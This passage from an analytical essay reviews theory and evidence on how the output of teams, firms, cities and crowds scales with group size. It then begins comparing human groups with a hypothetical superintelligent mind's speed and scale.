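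There are two reasons not to apply the formula directly to companies. Gunther derived it from a queue in which every machine requests service at the same moment, which gives the lowest output such a queue can have. People can avoid some of the waiting by spreading out their requests. The last row of the table is also implausible for a company, since many firms have thousands of employees and produce more than one person could. Either their β is tiny, or most of their employees never need to update each other.

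### Shared rewards and private effort

Members who understand each other perfectly can still waste effort if they want different things. Brooks gives the example of two equal programming partners who disagree about whose share of the computer's memory to use for a buffer. Economists have mostly studied a more general conflict over who does the work. A member who benefits from the group's output without doing a fair share of the work is free riding. If others cannot observe how hard people work, free riding is a case of moral hazard, which arises when people do not bear the full consequences of their choices.

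Suppose a group shares its output equally, and one member could add $100 to that output by working an extra day but values the day off at $30. In a group of two, the member would receive $50 for the extra day, so they work. In a group of four, they would receive only $25, so they stay home, even though the group as a whole would gain from the work.

Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that other ways of dividing the output do not solve the problem in general. In the model, as Border sets it out in *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), each member chooses a level of effort, but the group can observe only the total output and can base pay only on that. To choose the right effort, members must receive the full value of what they add, so each member's pay must rise by a dollar for every extra dollar of output. With *n* members, total pay would then rise by *n* dollars, which a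 group that pays out exactly what it produces cannot afford.

The loss can be severe. Suppose that effort *e* adds *e* to output and lowers the member's own payoff by *e*²/2. The group would do best if everyone chose *e* = 1, for a total output of *n*. With equal shares, members keep only 1/*n* of what they add, so each chooses *e* = 1/*n*. Total output is then 1, however large the group is. If effort lowers the member's payoff by *e*³/3 instead, total output grows as the square root of *n*. Experiments are needed to measure how much people slacken in groups, but the model shows that conflicting interests can produce sublinear scaling even without communication problems.

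Holmström's solution was to let money leave the group. An owner can pay everyone in full if output reaches a target, and keep most of the output if it falls short. A member who shirks then loses a full reward instead of a small share of the lost output. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that this works for members who are indifferent to risk, but not always for those who dislike it. Risk-averse members might respond to what he calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one member when output is low. No money has to leave the group, because the spared member can receive the fines.

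*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists two simple solutions for cases where moral hazard is the only problem. An outsider can offer group rewards, or the same people can work together repeatedly, which lets them punish shirkers later. The problem is harder when members also have private information. In professional cycling, each rider knows better than his team how fit he is that day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his managers had made riders support a leader who was unwell on a day when Cavendish was strong.

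Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that contracts can be more efficient in small teams than in large ones when an employer sees only joint output, and that American survey data on workers are consistent with this. They compare the employer's problem to a statistical test. If each member's output varies randomly and independently, the random variation in the total grows with the square root of the team's size. In a team of a hundred, the employer has to detect one person's shirking against ten times as much random variation as if that person worked alone.

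Other results suggest that size matters less than what an employer can observe. Rauh (2018), in *The O ring theory*, notes that an employer who can directly monitor each person's effort or output is certain to discover and punish anyone who shirks. *Joint Production in Teams* extends Holmström's model to output with several measurable dimensions. In a group of *n* members, an efficient contract that pays out exactly what the group produces then generally exists if the total number of choices members make, divided by *n* − 1, is less than the number of dimensions. If each member chooses only how hard to work, two dimensions are enough for any group of three or more. Holmström's result therefore depends on the employer having only a single total to observe. Most employers know more than that, but they need supervisors, reports and audits to find it out, and these are also coordination costs.

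### What a hierarchy saves and loses

Hierarchies avoid most of the channels that Brooks counted. If everyone except the head of an organisation reports to one manager, a hundred people need only 99 links instead of 4,950. The share of managers need not rise with size either. If every manager has ten subordinates, large and small firms alike have about one manager for every nine non-managers.

But messages then have to travel through several people, and each of them may misunderstand or leave something out. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this loss of control to explain why firms stop growing. He assumes that subordinates carry out only part of what a manager intends, because human attention and communication are limited, and that the losses compound at each level. If 90% of what the manager intends survives each level, about 66% is left after four.

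This loss grows slowly compared with the number of people. With ten subordinates per manager, an organization with three levels below the head has a thousand workers at the bottom, and one with four has ten thousand. At 90% per level, the thousand do the work of 729 and the ten thousand do the work of 6,561. Each tenfold increase in workers makes output nine times as large, so output grows as *N* to the power of about 0.95. Total output keeps rising as workers are added, although output per worker falls.

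Profit does peak in this example, because a worker's wage is the same in a tall hierarchy as in a short one. If a worker who carried out orders perfectly would produce output worth 1.5 times their wage, the output of a firm with four levels would be worth only 0.98 times its workers' wages, so the firm would lose money even before paying its managers. A firm can therefore be too large to make money and still do more than any smaller firm. The loss of control also depends on supervision. Employees who cannot tell when a manager is checking on them have a reason to work all the time, however many levels are above them.

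A firm could give each manager more subordinates to reduce the number of levels, but those subordinates would wait longer for decisions. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models this as a trade-off between managers' wages and delay, and finds that managers lower down should generally have more subordinates than those near the top. In terms of Gunther's formula, a hierarchy removes most of the updating between pairs but can add serial work. If 5% of every job needs a decision from the same director, who handles one matter at a time, Amdahl's limit of a twentyfold speedup applies however well everyone else is organised. Delegating decisions raises that limit, but the director loses some control.

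People in a hierarchy also need to talk to colleagues in other departments. Brooks thought a tree suited authority, because nobody should have two bosses, but was a barely passable description of who needs to talk to whom. He saw committees, task forces and staff groups as ways to make up for the missing links. Real organisations therefore have more than *N* − 1 channels, though usually far fewer than one for every pair of people.

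### Modules and prices

Dividing the work differently can reduce the need to communicate. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed that programmers should know only the details of their own part of a system and a precise description of how it connects to the others. Wide Awake Developers imagines people on three continents who each run a service that takes in and puts out data in agreed formats. They can change how their service works without telling anyone, as long as the formats stay the same.

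Brooks agreed that exact interfaces were good design, but thought that relying on them completely was "a recipe for disaster", because designers make mistakes in interfaces that others will find only if they can see the details. Twenty years later, in the book's anniversary edition, he conceded that Parnas had been right. To reduce the number of people who had to agree, Brooks suggested teams of ten, following a proposal by Harlan Mills. In each team, one chief programmer designs everything, like a surgeon, and the others assist. A group of two hundred would then have only twenty designers to coordinate, who form 190 possible pairs instead of the 19,900 among all two hundred people.

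Somebody still has to decide where the modules begin and end, and large groups do this badly. For OS/360, one manager said his ten architects could write the specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed, while another said his 150 programmers could do it on time. Brooks chose the larger group, which also finished three months late and produced worse specifications. He estimated that the lack of a unified design added a year to debugging.

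Prices can coordinate people who never meet and have no common plan. Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could gather all the scattered facts that good economic decisions depend on. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. They learn from the price how scarce tin has become and combine that with what they know about their own business.

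Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist alongside markets because using a market has costs, such as finding suppliers, bargaining and writing contracts. Williamson (1988) restates the idea in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, saying that firms have a role where they can organise a transaction more cheaply than a market can. Coase expected a firm to grow until organising one more transaction internally cost as much as carrying it out through the market.

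Coase also asked why one big firm does not produce everything. *Diseconomies of Scale* argues that if size had no disadvantages, industries would merge until a single global firm was left, which is not happening. This is reasonable evidence that a firm's internal costs rise at some point. However, the argument compares one larger firm with several smaller ones that trade with each other. The market connecting them is also a form of coordination, and it reaches many more people than any firm does, so the limit on firm size does not apply to societies.

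Prices also have limits. The engine and structure of a rocket affect each other in hundreds of ways, and engineers cannot work out these interactions from the price of engines. They have to talk to each other, or agree on an interface and accept a somewhat worse rocket. Modules and markets reduce communication less when the parts of a job depend heavily on each other.

### Knowledge that everyone can use

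The benefits of communication may also grow faster than membership. Any number of people can use the same method, so one member's discovery can help all the others. Suppose each member finds one improvement that raises everyone's output by 0.1% of its original level. Output per member then rises by 1% in a group of ten, 10% in a group of a hundred, and 100% in a group of a thousand. Total output therefore grows faster than membership, at least until the group runs out of improvements or people no longer have time to learn them.

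Brooks's problem returns when people have to spend time learning about each other's improvements. If a thousand people each read about a thousand improvements, the group does a million readings. An improvement in a shared tool avoids this, because programmers can benefit from a faster computer without reading about its design. Knowledge therefore raises output per member most when people can build it into things that others can use without understanding how they work.

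A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, even though science should benefit greatly from shared knowledge. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, because scientists have time to read only a small part of what their colleagues write and most new work goes unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. One described research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, where a fairly simple first experiment won a Nobel Prize but publishable experiments soon became extremely difficult. This commenter also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

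The first commenter had not put the data online, and counts of "significant" advances depend heavily on who compiles the list. Even if the decline is real, we cannot tell from it how much is due to coordination, because the number of scientists and the difficulty of the remaining problems rose together. As with Brooks's large and small programs, a fair test would need groups of different sizes to work on the same problem.

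### Falling output, a peak size and a ceiling

The claim that coordination holds large groups back can mean that output per member falls as a group grows, that total output peaks at some size, or that there is a limit to what a group can do. These claims need different evidence, but writers often give evidence that output per member falls and then argue as if they had shown a limit.

The best-supported claim is that output per member falls as a group grows, provided that the job has a fixed size and its parts depend on each other. Serial work alone is enough to cause this, even if everyone communicates perfectly and wants the same thing. The claim need not hold for separate tasks or for groups that gain enough from shared knowledge. Even when output per member falls, total output can grow without limit. If it grows as the square root of group size, a group can double its output by becoming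 four times as large, as long as it can find and pay the people.

A peak size needs stronger assumptions. Beyond the peak, additional members must hinder the group more than they help it, and the group must be unable to leave anyone out. In the example with a peak at 31 workers, a manager with a hundred could assign 31 to the job and give the other 69 something else to do. The group's best result would then stay at 9.0 as it grew, instead of falling to 6.3. Real organisations sometimes grow past their best size, for instance because managers gain status from having more staff, or because every department insists on being consulted. A better organisation could correct this by using its people well. A peak is harder to avoid where members have a right to take part, as in a parliament or an alliance that requires unanimity.

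Coordination costs are the weakest argument for a ceiling on a group's ability. Amdahl's law limits only how much faster a group can finish a job by a given method. Suppose a company can design an airliner at most twenty times as fast as one person could, if that person lived long enough and knew enough. The company can still design airliners that no one person will ever design, and it may also find a method with less serial work. Showing that some problems are too hard for a group of any size would require an argument about the quality of its members' ideas or the group's ability to recognise good ones. High coordination costs make large groups of people slow and expensive, which matters a great deal in a race against something faster, but they do not show that such a group could never solve a particular problem given enough time.

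## What studies of teams, companies and cities have measured

Since the nineteenth century, researchers have given the same task to groups of different sizes, but the groups have almost always had fewer than ten people. To study larger groups, researchers compare existing projects, companies and cities, which differ in much more than size.

Many of these studies summarise their results with an exponent *b*, where the output of a group of size *N* is proportional to *N* to the power *b*. Doubling the group multiplies output by about 2.2 if the exponent is 1.15, and by about 1.8 if it is 0.85. A group a hundred times as large produces about 200 times as much at 1.15 and about 50 times as much at 0.85. An exponent applies only to the range of sizes in the data, and it depends heavily on what the researcher counts as output.

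### Pulling and shouting

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, collected the oldest measurements in the 1880s. He wanted to learn how workers can best push or pull a load, and comparing groups with individuals was a side interest. For decades psychologists knew his results only from a short German summary published in 1927. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes the original report.

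*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that Ringelmann's workers pulled on a rope with an average force of 63 kg alone, 160 kg in groups of three and 248 kg in groups of eight. The average force per person was therefore 85% of the solo figure in groups of three and 49% in groups of eight. A group of eight still pulled almost four times as hard as one worker, which means that total force grew as group size to the power of about 0.66 between one worker and eight.

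Ringelmann blamed the loss on poor coordination, because people on a rope pull at slightly different moments and angles, though he knew that motivation could matter too. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, tried to separate the two causes. They built a frame with footrests and a taut rope, so that nobody slipped or had to hold the rope up. In the first experiment, male students in 17 groups of six pulled alone and in every group size up to six. The average pull per person fell to 91% of the solo pull in pairs and 82% in threes. It changed little after that and was still 78% in groups of six.

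In the second experiment, each of 36 blindfolded men pulled at the front of the rope. Up to five assistants stood behind him, swaying the rope and making sounds of effort but not pulling. Each man was pulling alone, so poor coordination could not affect the result. The men's pull nevertheless fell to 85% of their solo strength when they believed two others were helping, and to 86% when they believed five were.

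If the two experiments are compared, reduced effort would explain 15 of the 18 percentage points lost in groups of three, and 14 of the 22 lost in groups of six. The split is rough because different men took part in each experiment. Latane and colleagues also pointed out a flaw in the design. The assistants who were not on the rope stood and watched, so a man had his largest audience when he pulled alone and may have tried harder as a result.

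Latane and colleagues kept the audience constant in their own experiments. In the first, eight groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could. Sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. In the second, six new groups wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so the experimenters could make a man who was shouting alone believe that others were shouting with him. In real groups of six, each man produced 36% of his solo output. When he only believed he was shouting in a group of six, he produced 74%. Of the 64 percentage points lost in real groups of six, 26 came from lower effort, which the researchers call "social loafing", and 38 from poor coordination. In pairs, 18 points came from lower effort and 16 from poor coordination. The researchers summarise the split as half and half.

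Coordination has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in Brooks's software projects. The group loses volume because sound waves partly cancel each other, voices point in different directions, and people are loudest at different moments, but nobody has to exchange information. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people try less hard in groups, but they provide little evidence about how much effort exchanging information takes.

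Latane and colleagues also fitted a curve to the imaginary groups, in which effort per person falls as group size to the power −0.14, so total effort would grow as group size to the power 0.86. It would be a mistake to extend this curve to a company of a thousand employees, where it implies that each works at 38% of capacity. The curve rests on three group sizes, the largest of which was six. The experiment also encouraged loafing, since the students had no stake in the result and, in the real groups, nobody could tell who was slacking.

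Latane and colleagues expected loafing to disappear if people could identify and reward each person's contribution, which fits Holmström's theory of teams. They contrast Soviet collective farms with Israeli ones, the kibbutzim. In the Soviet Union, private plots took up less than 1% of farmland but produced 21% of the value of farm output because, they suggest, peasants felt little responsibility for the results on the collective fields. On kibbutzim, cows gave 21% more milk in 1963 than other Israeli cows. Neither figure isolates the effect of effort, since Soviet families could have used their plots for the most valuable produce and kibbutzim may have had better equipment. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that larger groups inevitably loaf more.

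### Solving problems together

Most thinking does not add up everyone's effort the way pulling on a rope does. AI Impacts lists several experiments in which groups beat individuals at mental tasks, including Shaw's 1932 study of reasoning problems. In Thorndike's 1938 study, groups did better at vocabulary tests, finishing limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups got through mazes faster and with fewer false moves.

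However, beating a typical individual is a weak test. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, at least one of four people working separately will solve it 59% of the time. A group of four that succeeds 59% of the time has only recognised its best member's answer. A stricter test compares the group with the best of an equal number of people working alone.

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin and colleagues, 2006), participants had to work out a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters, then guessed at the code and learned whether the guess was right. For example, if A is 3, B is 5 and H is 8, asking for A + B returns H. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex equations than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone,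 and solved the code in fewer trials. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006), groups of three did better than both pairs and the best individuals on another kind of arithmetic puzzle in which letters replace digits.

This is evidence against the simple model in which a group can only choose among ideas its members have already completed. By talking, people can evidently build a better strategy than any of them would have used alone. But adding more members soon stopped helping. In the letters-to-numbers experiment, groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and in Taylor and Faust's 1952 study of "twenty questions", groups of four did no better than pairs. A group of five that needs as many trials as a group of three uses two-thirds more labour for the same result.

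This plateau may be due to the task rather than to coordination. Any code takes some minimum number of trials to crack, and a group of three may already come close to it. With a harder code, the fourth and fifth members might have helped. Most laboratory groups also consist of people who have never worked together. AI Impacts describes a 2015 study by McHaney and others in which established groups were better at detecting deception than newly formed ones, while earlier research had found newly formed groups no better than individuals. Experiments with strangers may therefore understate what a practised team can do.

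### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. Superintelligence requires ability across nearly all tasks, and it would make little sense to call a group generally intelligent if its success at one task did not predict its success at others.

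"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010) reports two studies of 699 people in total, the first with 40 groups of three and the second with 152 groups of two to five. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, which is within the usual range of 30 to 50% for tests of individuals. In the first study, a group's score on this factor had a correlation of 0.52 with its success at checkers against a computer. The members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18 with that success, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 40 groups.

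The factor correlated more strongly with group members' average skill at reading emotions from people's eyes (0.26) than with their average intelligence (0.15). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

Critics doubted that the factor was real. Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

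Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then reviewed 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt had failed at least in part. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relevant correlations reliably. The factor's average correlation with performance on a separate task was 0.26, half the figure from the checkers games. In the few studies that allowed the comparison, members' average intelligence had almost no correlation with performance (0.06). Three earlier reviews of group performance had put this correlation at about 0.28, which suggests that the newer studies used unusual tasks or were too small.

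In the same year, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together was the best predictor of a group's score, ahead of their individual skill. The dataset is much larger than Woolley's original one, but Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so it does not resolve the complaint about independent replication. *High-performing teams*, a later experiment, found no significant relationship between group scores and turn-taking, skill at reading emotions or the proportion of women, all of which Woolley and colleagues had linked to the factor. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) has since proposed a more complicated structure with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning.

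Groups probably differ somewhat in general ability, though how much is disputed. Either way, this research cannot show what happens as groups grow, because the groups in Rowe's review had two to six members. The scores also rank groups against each other, so a factor that explains why one team of four outperforms another would not show that a team of forty outperforms both.

### A champion against the world

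In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. Each side had about a day per move. Four strong young players published recommendations, people argued about them on a forum, and the World played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and afterwards said he had never put so much effort into a game.

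In 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, played a similar game on Chess.com. The Associated Press reported that more than 143,000 people played against him and forced a draw. The game was freestyle chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use.

The World chose each move by vote, so Kasparov's win is weak evidence that no number of ordinary players can match one exceptional mind. Voting selects the most popular move each turn, but a good plan needs several moves that fit together. If 40% of voters want to attack and 35% want to defend, a few people changing their minds can turn an attack into a defence halfway through. Weak players could also outvote strong ones who had seen further ahead. The World's ten best analysts might have done better than all 50,000 participants if they had chosen the moves themselves.

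Voting may also have made the group much smaller than it looked. Most people who follow a published recommendation add no thought of their own. To the extent that voters did this, Kasparov was effectively playing only against the four advisers and the most active people on the forum.

Computer assistance weakens the inference further. In 1999, players on the World's side openly analysed positions with chess programs, which were then roughly as strong as the best humans. By 2025, anyone could run a free program that was far stronger than Carlsen. Nobody could check whether any of the 143,000 participants used one, and a minority who did could have steered the discussion or the vote. The draw therefore cannot show that a crowd of humans plays as well as Carlsen, or that crowds had improved since 1999.

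The time limit favoured the World in both games. A group that needs hours to discuss and vote could not play with only three minutes for the whole game, whereas Carlsen plays such games very well. Two games are also too few to estimate an exponent. That would require teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand to play the same opponent many times, using the same voting rule and no chess programs.

### The dispute over open-source software

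Open-source projects, in which anyone can propose changes to a program, keep a public record of every change, so researchers can study teams with thousands of members. Two groups at ETH Zurich used these records and came to opposite conclusions. Didier Sornette and colleagues reported in 2014 that output grows faster than team size. Their paper's title includes the equation 1 + 1 = 2.5, which would mean an exponent of about 1.3. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported in 2016 that output grows more slowly than team size in all 58 projects they studied. Their data covered more than 30,000 developers and 500,000 recorded changes, according to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019).

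Both sides first attributed their conflicting results to the choice of projects. Of Sornette's 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Thomas Maillart and Sornette argued that superlinear growth holds only up to about 30 to 50 developers, in which case both results could be right.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each method to the other side's projects. The choice of method affected the results much more than the choice of projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

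| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without the filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Gut and Goldman discovered the filter in the table when they could not reproduce Sornette's numbers without it. Sornette's team divided each project into 250-day periods, estimated an exponent for each period and averaged the exponents. The team seems to have left out every period whose exponent was not clearly different from zero. An exponent near zero means that extra people added almost nothing, so the filter removed many of the periods that were the strongest evidence against superlinear growth.

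Scholtes's method has the opposite bias. It includes the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, perhaps over years. This makes them look extraordinarily productive in the records, and the larger teams that follow look slow by comparison. Leaving out the first 330 days removes much of this effect.

With both corrections, the two methods still disagree about almost half of the projects. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each method counted the team. Sornette counted the people who contributed within the same five days. In a busy week before a release, more people contribute and each of them also does more, which produces superlinear growth even if nobody makes anyone else more productive. Scholtes counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. Someone who fixed one spelling mistake nine months ago and has done nothing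 since still counts as a full member, which makes large teams appear less productive per person. Gut and Goldman leave the effect of these time windows to future research.

Another possible cause is that the work gets harder as a project ages. An old program has more parts that a change could break, so each change may take longer whatever the size of the team. Projects also usually gain contributors as they age, and Scholtes fitted one line to the whole life of each project. Sornette used shorter periods, so this problem is less likely to affect those results.

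Other studies that Gut and Goldman review agree more closely. Gote and colleagues, who refined Scholtes's approach, found that output per person rises slightly with size in teams of fewer than 20 and falls in larger ones. They also found lower productivity where people spend more of their time changing code that someone else wrote. This is about as close as these studies get to observing the effort of coordination directly, since a person has to understand a colleague's code before changing it. Murić and colleagues studied only projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found that output grew superlinearly with team size, an effect that weakened beyond ten contributors.

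Murić and colleagues also measured how evenly a team shares its work, using an "effective team size". Ten people who each do a tenth of the work have an effective size of ten. If one of them does 91% and the others do 1% each, the effective size is about 1.6. For a given number of contributors, teams with a smaller effective size were more productive. Brooks had recommended a similar arrangement, with one chief programmer and a team of assistants.

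The evidence from commercial software is less clear. Lavazza and colleagues used industry data that count the functions a program provides, and in most cases they could not tell whether larger scale helped or hurt. The open-source results above all rely on counts of edits to files or characters. Counting functions is closer to measuring useful output, because a developer who deletes useless lines may do more good than one who adds them.

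### Research over time

Several commenters quoted in the previous section disagreed about why output per scientist seems to have fallen. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb provide much better data on this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measure research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and skilled workers' wages. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year from the 1930s onwards.

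The chip industry probably hired more researchers because the work had become harder. As the paper's title suggests, doubling the density of a modern chip is probably harder than doubling the density of a chip from 1971. If group size were the only cause of the decline, the exponent would be zero, since 18 times as many researchers achieved the same rate of improvement. The industry could then have dismissed 17 of every 18 researchers without slowing down, which hardly anyone believes. Coordination costs may have added to the decline, but these figures don't show how much.

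The result also depends on measuring improvement in percentages. Each doubling adds as many transistors as the chip already had. If we count the transistors added instead, a researcher today achieves far more than one did in 1971. Economists who study growth rates naturally use percentages, but a percentage is not obviously the right measure of how much a group of people can think up.

### Cities and companies

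Comparing groups at the same point in time can avoid the problem of rising difficulty. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compares cities this way. The table shows some of its exponents for the United States.

| What they counted | Exponent | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | 2.4 times as many |
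| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 2.2 times as many |
| Total wages | 1.12 | 2.2 times as much |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 1.7 times as many |

In a city ten times as large as another, the average person would earn about 30% more and produce almost twice as many patents. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to contact between people, which spreads ideas but also makes crime easier. The number of petrol stations grows more slowly than the population, with an exponent below 1. Such sublinear growth is a loss only when it applies to output, and here it is an advantage because a large city needs fewer stations per person.

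Patents and wages may also rise faster than population because ambitious and highly educated people move to large cities, as do the industries that employ them. The exponents could then be above 1 even if living in a large city made nobody more inventive. Cosma Shalizi argued in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) that city totals also make the pattern look far tidier than it is, because any total rises with population. When he looked at output and income per person instead, size explained little of the difference between cities, and a power law fitted no better than other curves. The remaining advantage of big cities came largely from specialised service industries that cluster there.

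Even so, the data on cities are hard to reconcile with a general law that people become less productive as their numbers grow. If the losses from congestion and coordination grew as fast as the number of pairs of people, attracting talented residents could not make up for them in a city of ten million. Cities avoid these losses because most pairs of residents never need to coordinate, except through prices.

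Companies' sales and profits, by contrast, seem to grow more slowly than their staff. The physicist Geoffrey West, one of Bettencourt's co-authors, compared nearly 30,000 publicly traded American companies in his book *Scale* (2017). He found that such measures scale with the number of employees, with an exponent of about 0.9. A company with ten times the staff would have about eight times the sales. West blames bureaucracy, which he thinks crowds out innovation as firms grow.

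An exponent of 0.9 indicates a mild loss, close to what Williamson's model of a hierarchy gave when 90% of a manager's intention survived each level. But this agreement is weak support for the model, because a similar exponent can arise without any loss from coordination. Supermarkets need far more staff for each dollar of sales than oil companies do. If businesses that need a lot of labour tend to be the largest employers, sales per employee will fall with size across the whole economy, even if every supermarket chain becomes more efficient as it grows. A company can also raise its sales per employee immediately by replacing its cleaning staff with contractors.

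Comparisons between companies have a further problem, because owners choose how large their companies become. A well-run firm can keep growing when a badly run one has to stop, so the largest firms are unusually able organisations. A typical company that doubles its staff may do considerably worse than the comparison suggests.

### Where output per person falls

The evidence for sublinear scaling is strongest for small groups that pool their effort so that nobody can trace individual contributions, because experimenters assigned people to groups of different sizes and measured output in physical units. The evidence is also fairly good for problems of a fixed size, where adding people beyond the third or fourth often makes no noticeable difference. In open-source teams of more than about 20 people, output per person plausibly falls as the team grows, but this is unsettled. Scholtes and Gote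 both found a decline, but Gote's study builds on Scholtes's, and Sornette's method gives the opposite result for most of Scholtes's large projects.

Sublinear scaling is not a general rule. Wages and patents in cities are exceptions, whatever the reason, and the smallest open-source teams probably are too. The difficulty of the problems could explain most of the decline in the history of research, and the mix of industries could explain all of the decline among companies.

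Almost all of these studies also measure how much a group produces, and very few measure how hard a problem it can solve. A larger group can produce less per person and still solve problems that are too hard for a smaller one. In the letters-to-numbers experiment, groups outperformed their best members, but the groups had at most five people and the puzzle was one that individuals could also solve. Nobody has measured how the hardest problem a group can solve changes as it grows from ten people to ten thousand.

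## What a single superintelligent mind could do that a group of people cannot

Claims about what no group of people could do, however large, rest mostly on argument. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest list of such claims in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website he helped to found. He argues that a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have picked out its strongest player, but would probably not have played much better than that person and would have lost to the world champion. By contrast, the best airliner that Boeing can design is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. Yudkowsky concludes that companies are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, and at most as good as a very able person at everything else.

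He expects a superintelligent machine to escape this limit because it could think faster, hold a large problem in one mind, and change its own methods of thinking. It could also copy itself, which matters mainly for groups of AI systems.

### The speed of one chain of thought

Adding people never makes a single chain of thought faster. Suppose an argument has forty steps, each of which takes an hour and depends on the result of the previous one. One person finishes in forty hours. A company with a hundred thousand employees could work on a huge number of such arguments at once, but each would still take forty hours, and usually much longer, because the work waits in someone's inbox each time it changes hands.

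There is a partial exception when each step can only end in yes or no. A group can then work on all the steps at once by assigning two people to each, one who assumes the previous answer was yes and one who assumes it was no. About eighty people would finish in an hour, plus the time it takes to trace the correct path through their answers. Companies do something similar when they draw up emergency plans. This works only when each step has few possible results, because nobody can prepare for a million possible ideas.

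A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would finish the forty steps in under two and a half minutes. Arbital adds that such speed could magnify a small lead over competitors. If the best AI project were two months ahead of the second-best, an AI running at a thousand times human speed could do about 170 years of thinking in that time.

Faster thinking helps less when the work also involves waiting. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast and can use computers, but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they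 might progress only fifty times as fast, which would still be a great deal.

By Amdahl's law, a fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold speed-up implies that thinking takes up about 98% of the time. This seems high for a field in which people often wait for computers to finish an experiment. If thinking took up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the rate of progress. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments, which would raise the share of thinking, but nobody knows by how much. Delays are harder to avoid in other fields, such as medicine, where faster thinking does not make patients recover sooner. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a possible future in which science becomes extremely fast only where thinking had been the main bottleneck, and gives medicine as an example of a field where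 it had not.

### One large mind

A company adds brainpower by hiring people, who then have to share their thoughts in words. Yudkowsky argues that a machine could instead run one mind on more hardware, with far more information passing between its parts than speech can carry. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes an exchange in which Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, similarly said that the brains in an organisation are limited to the size of skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

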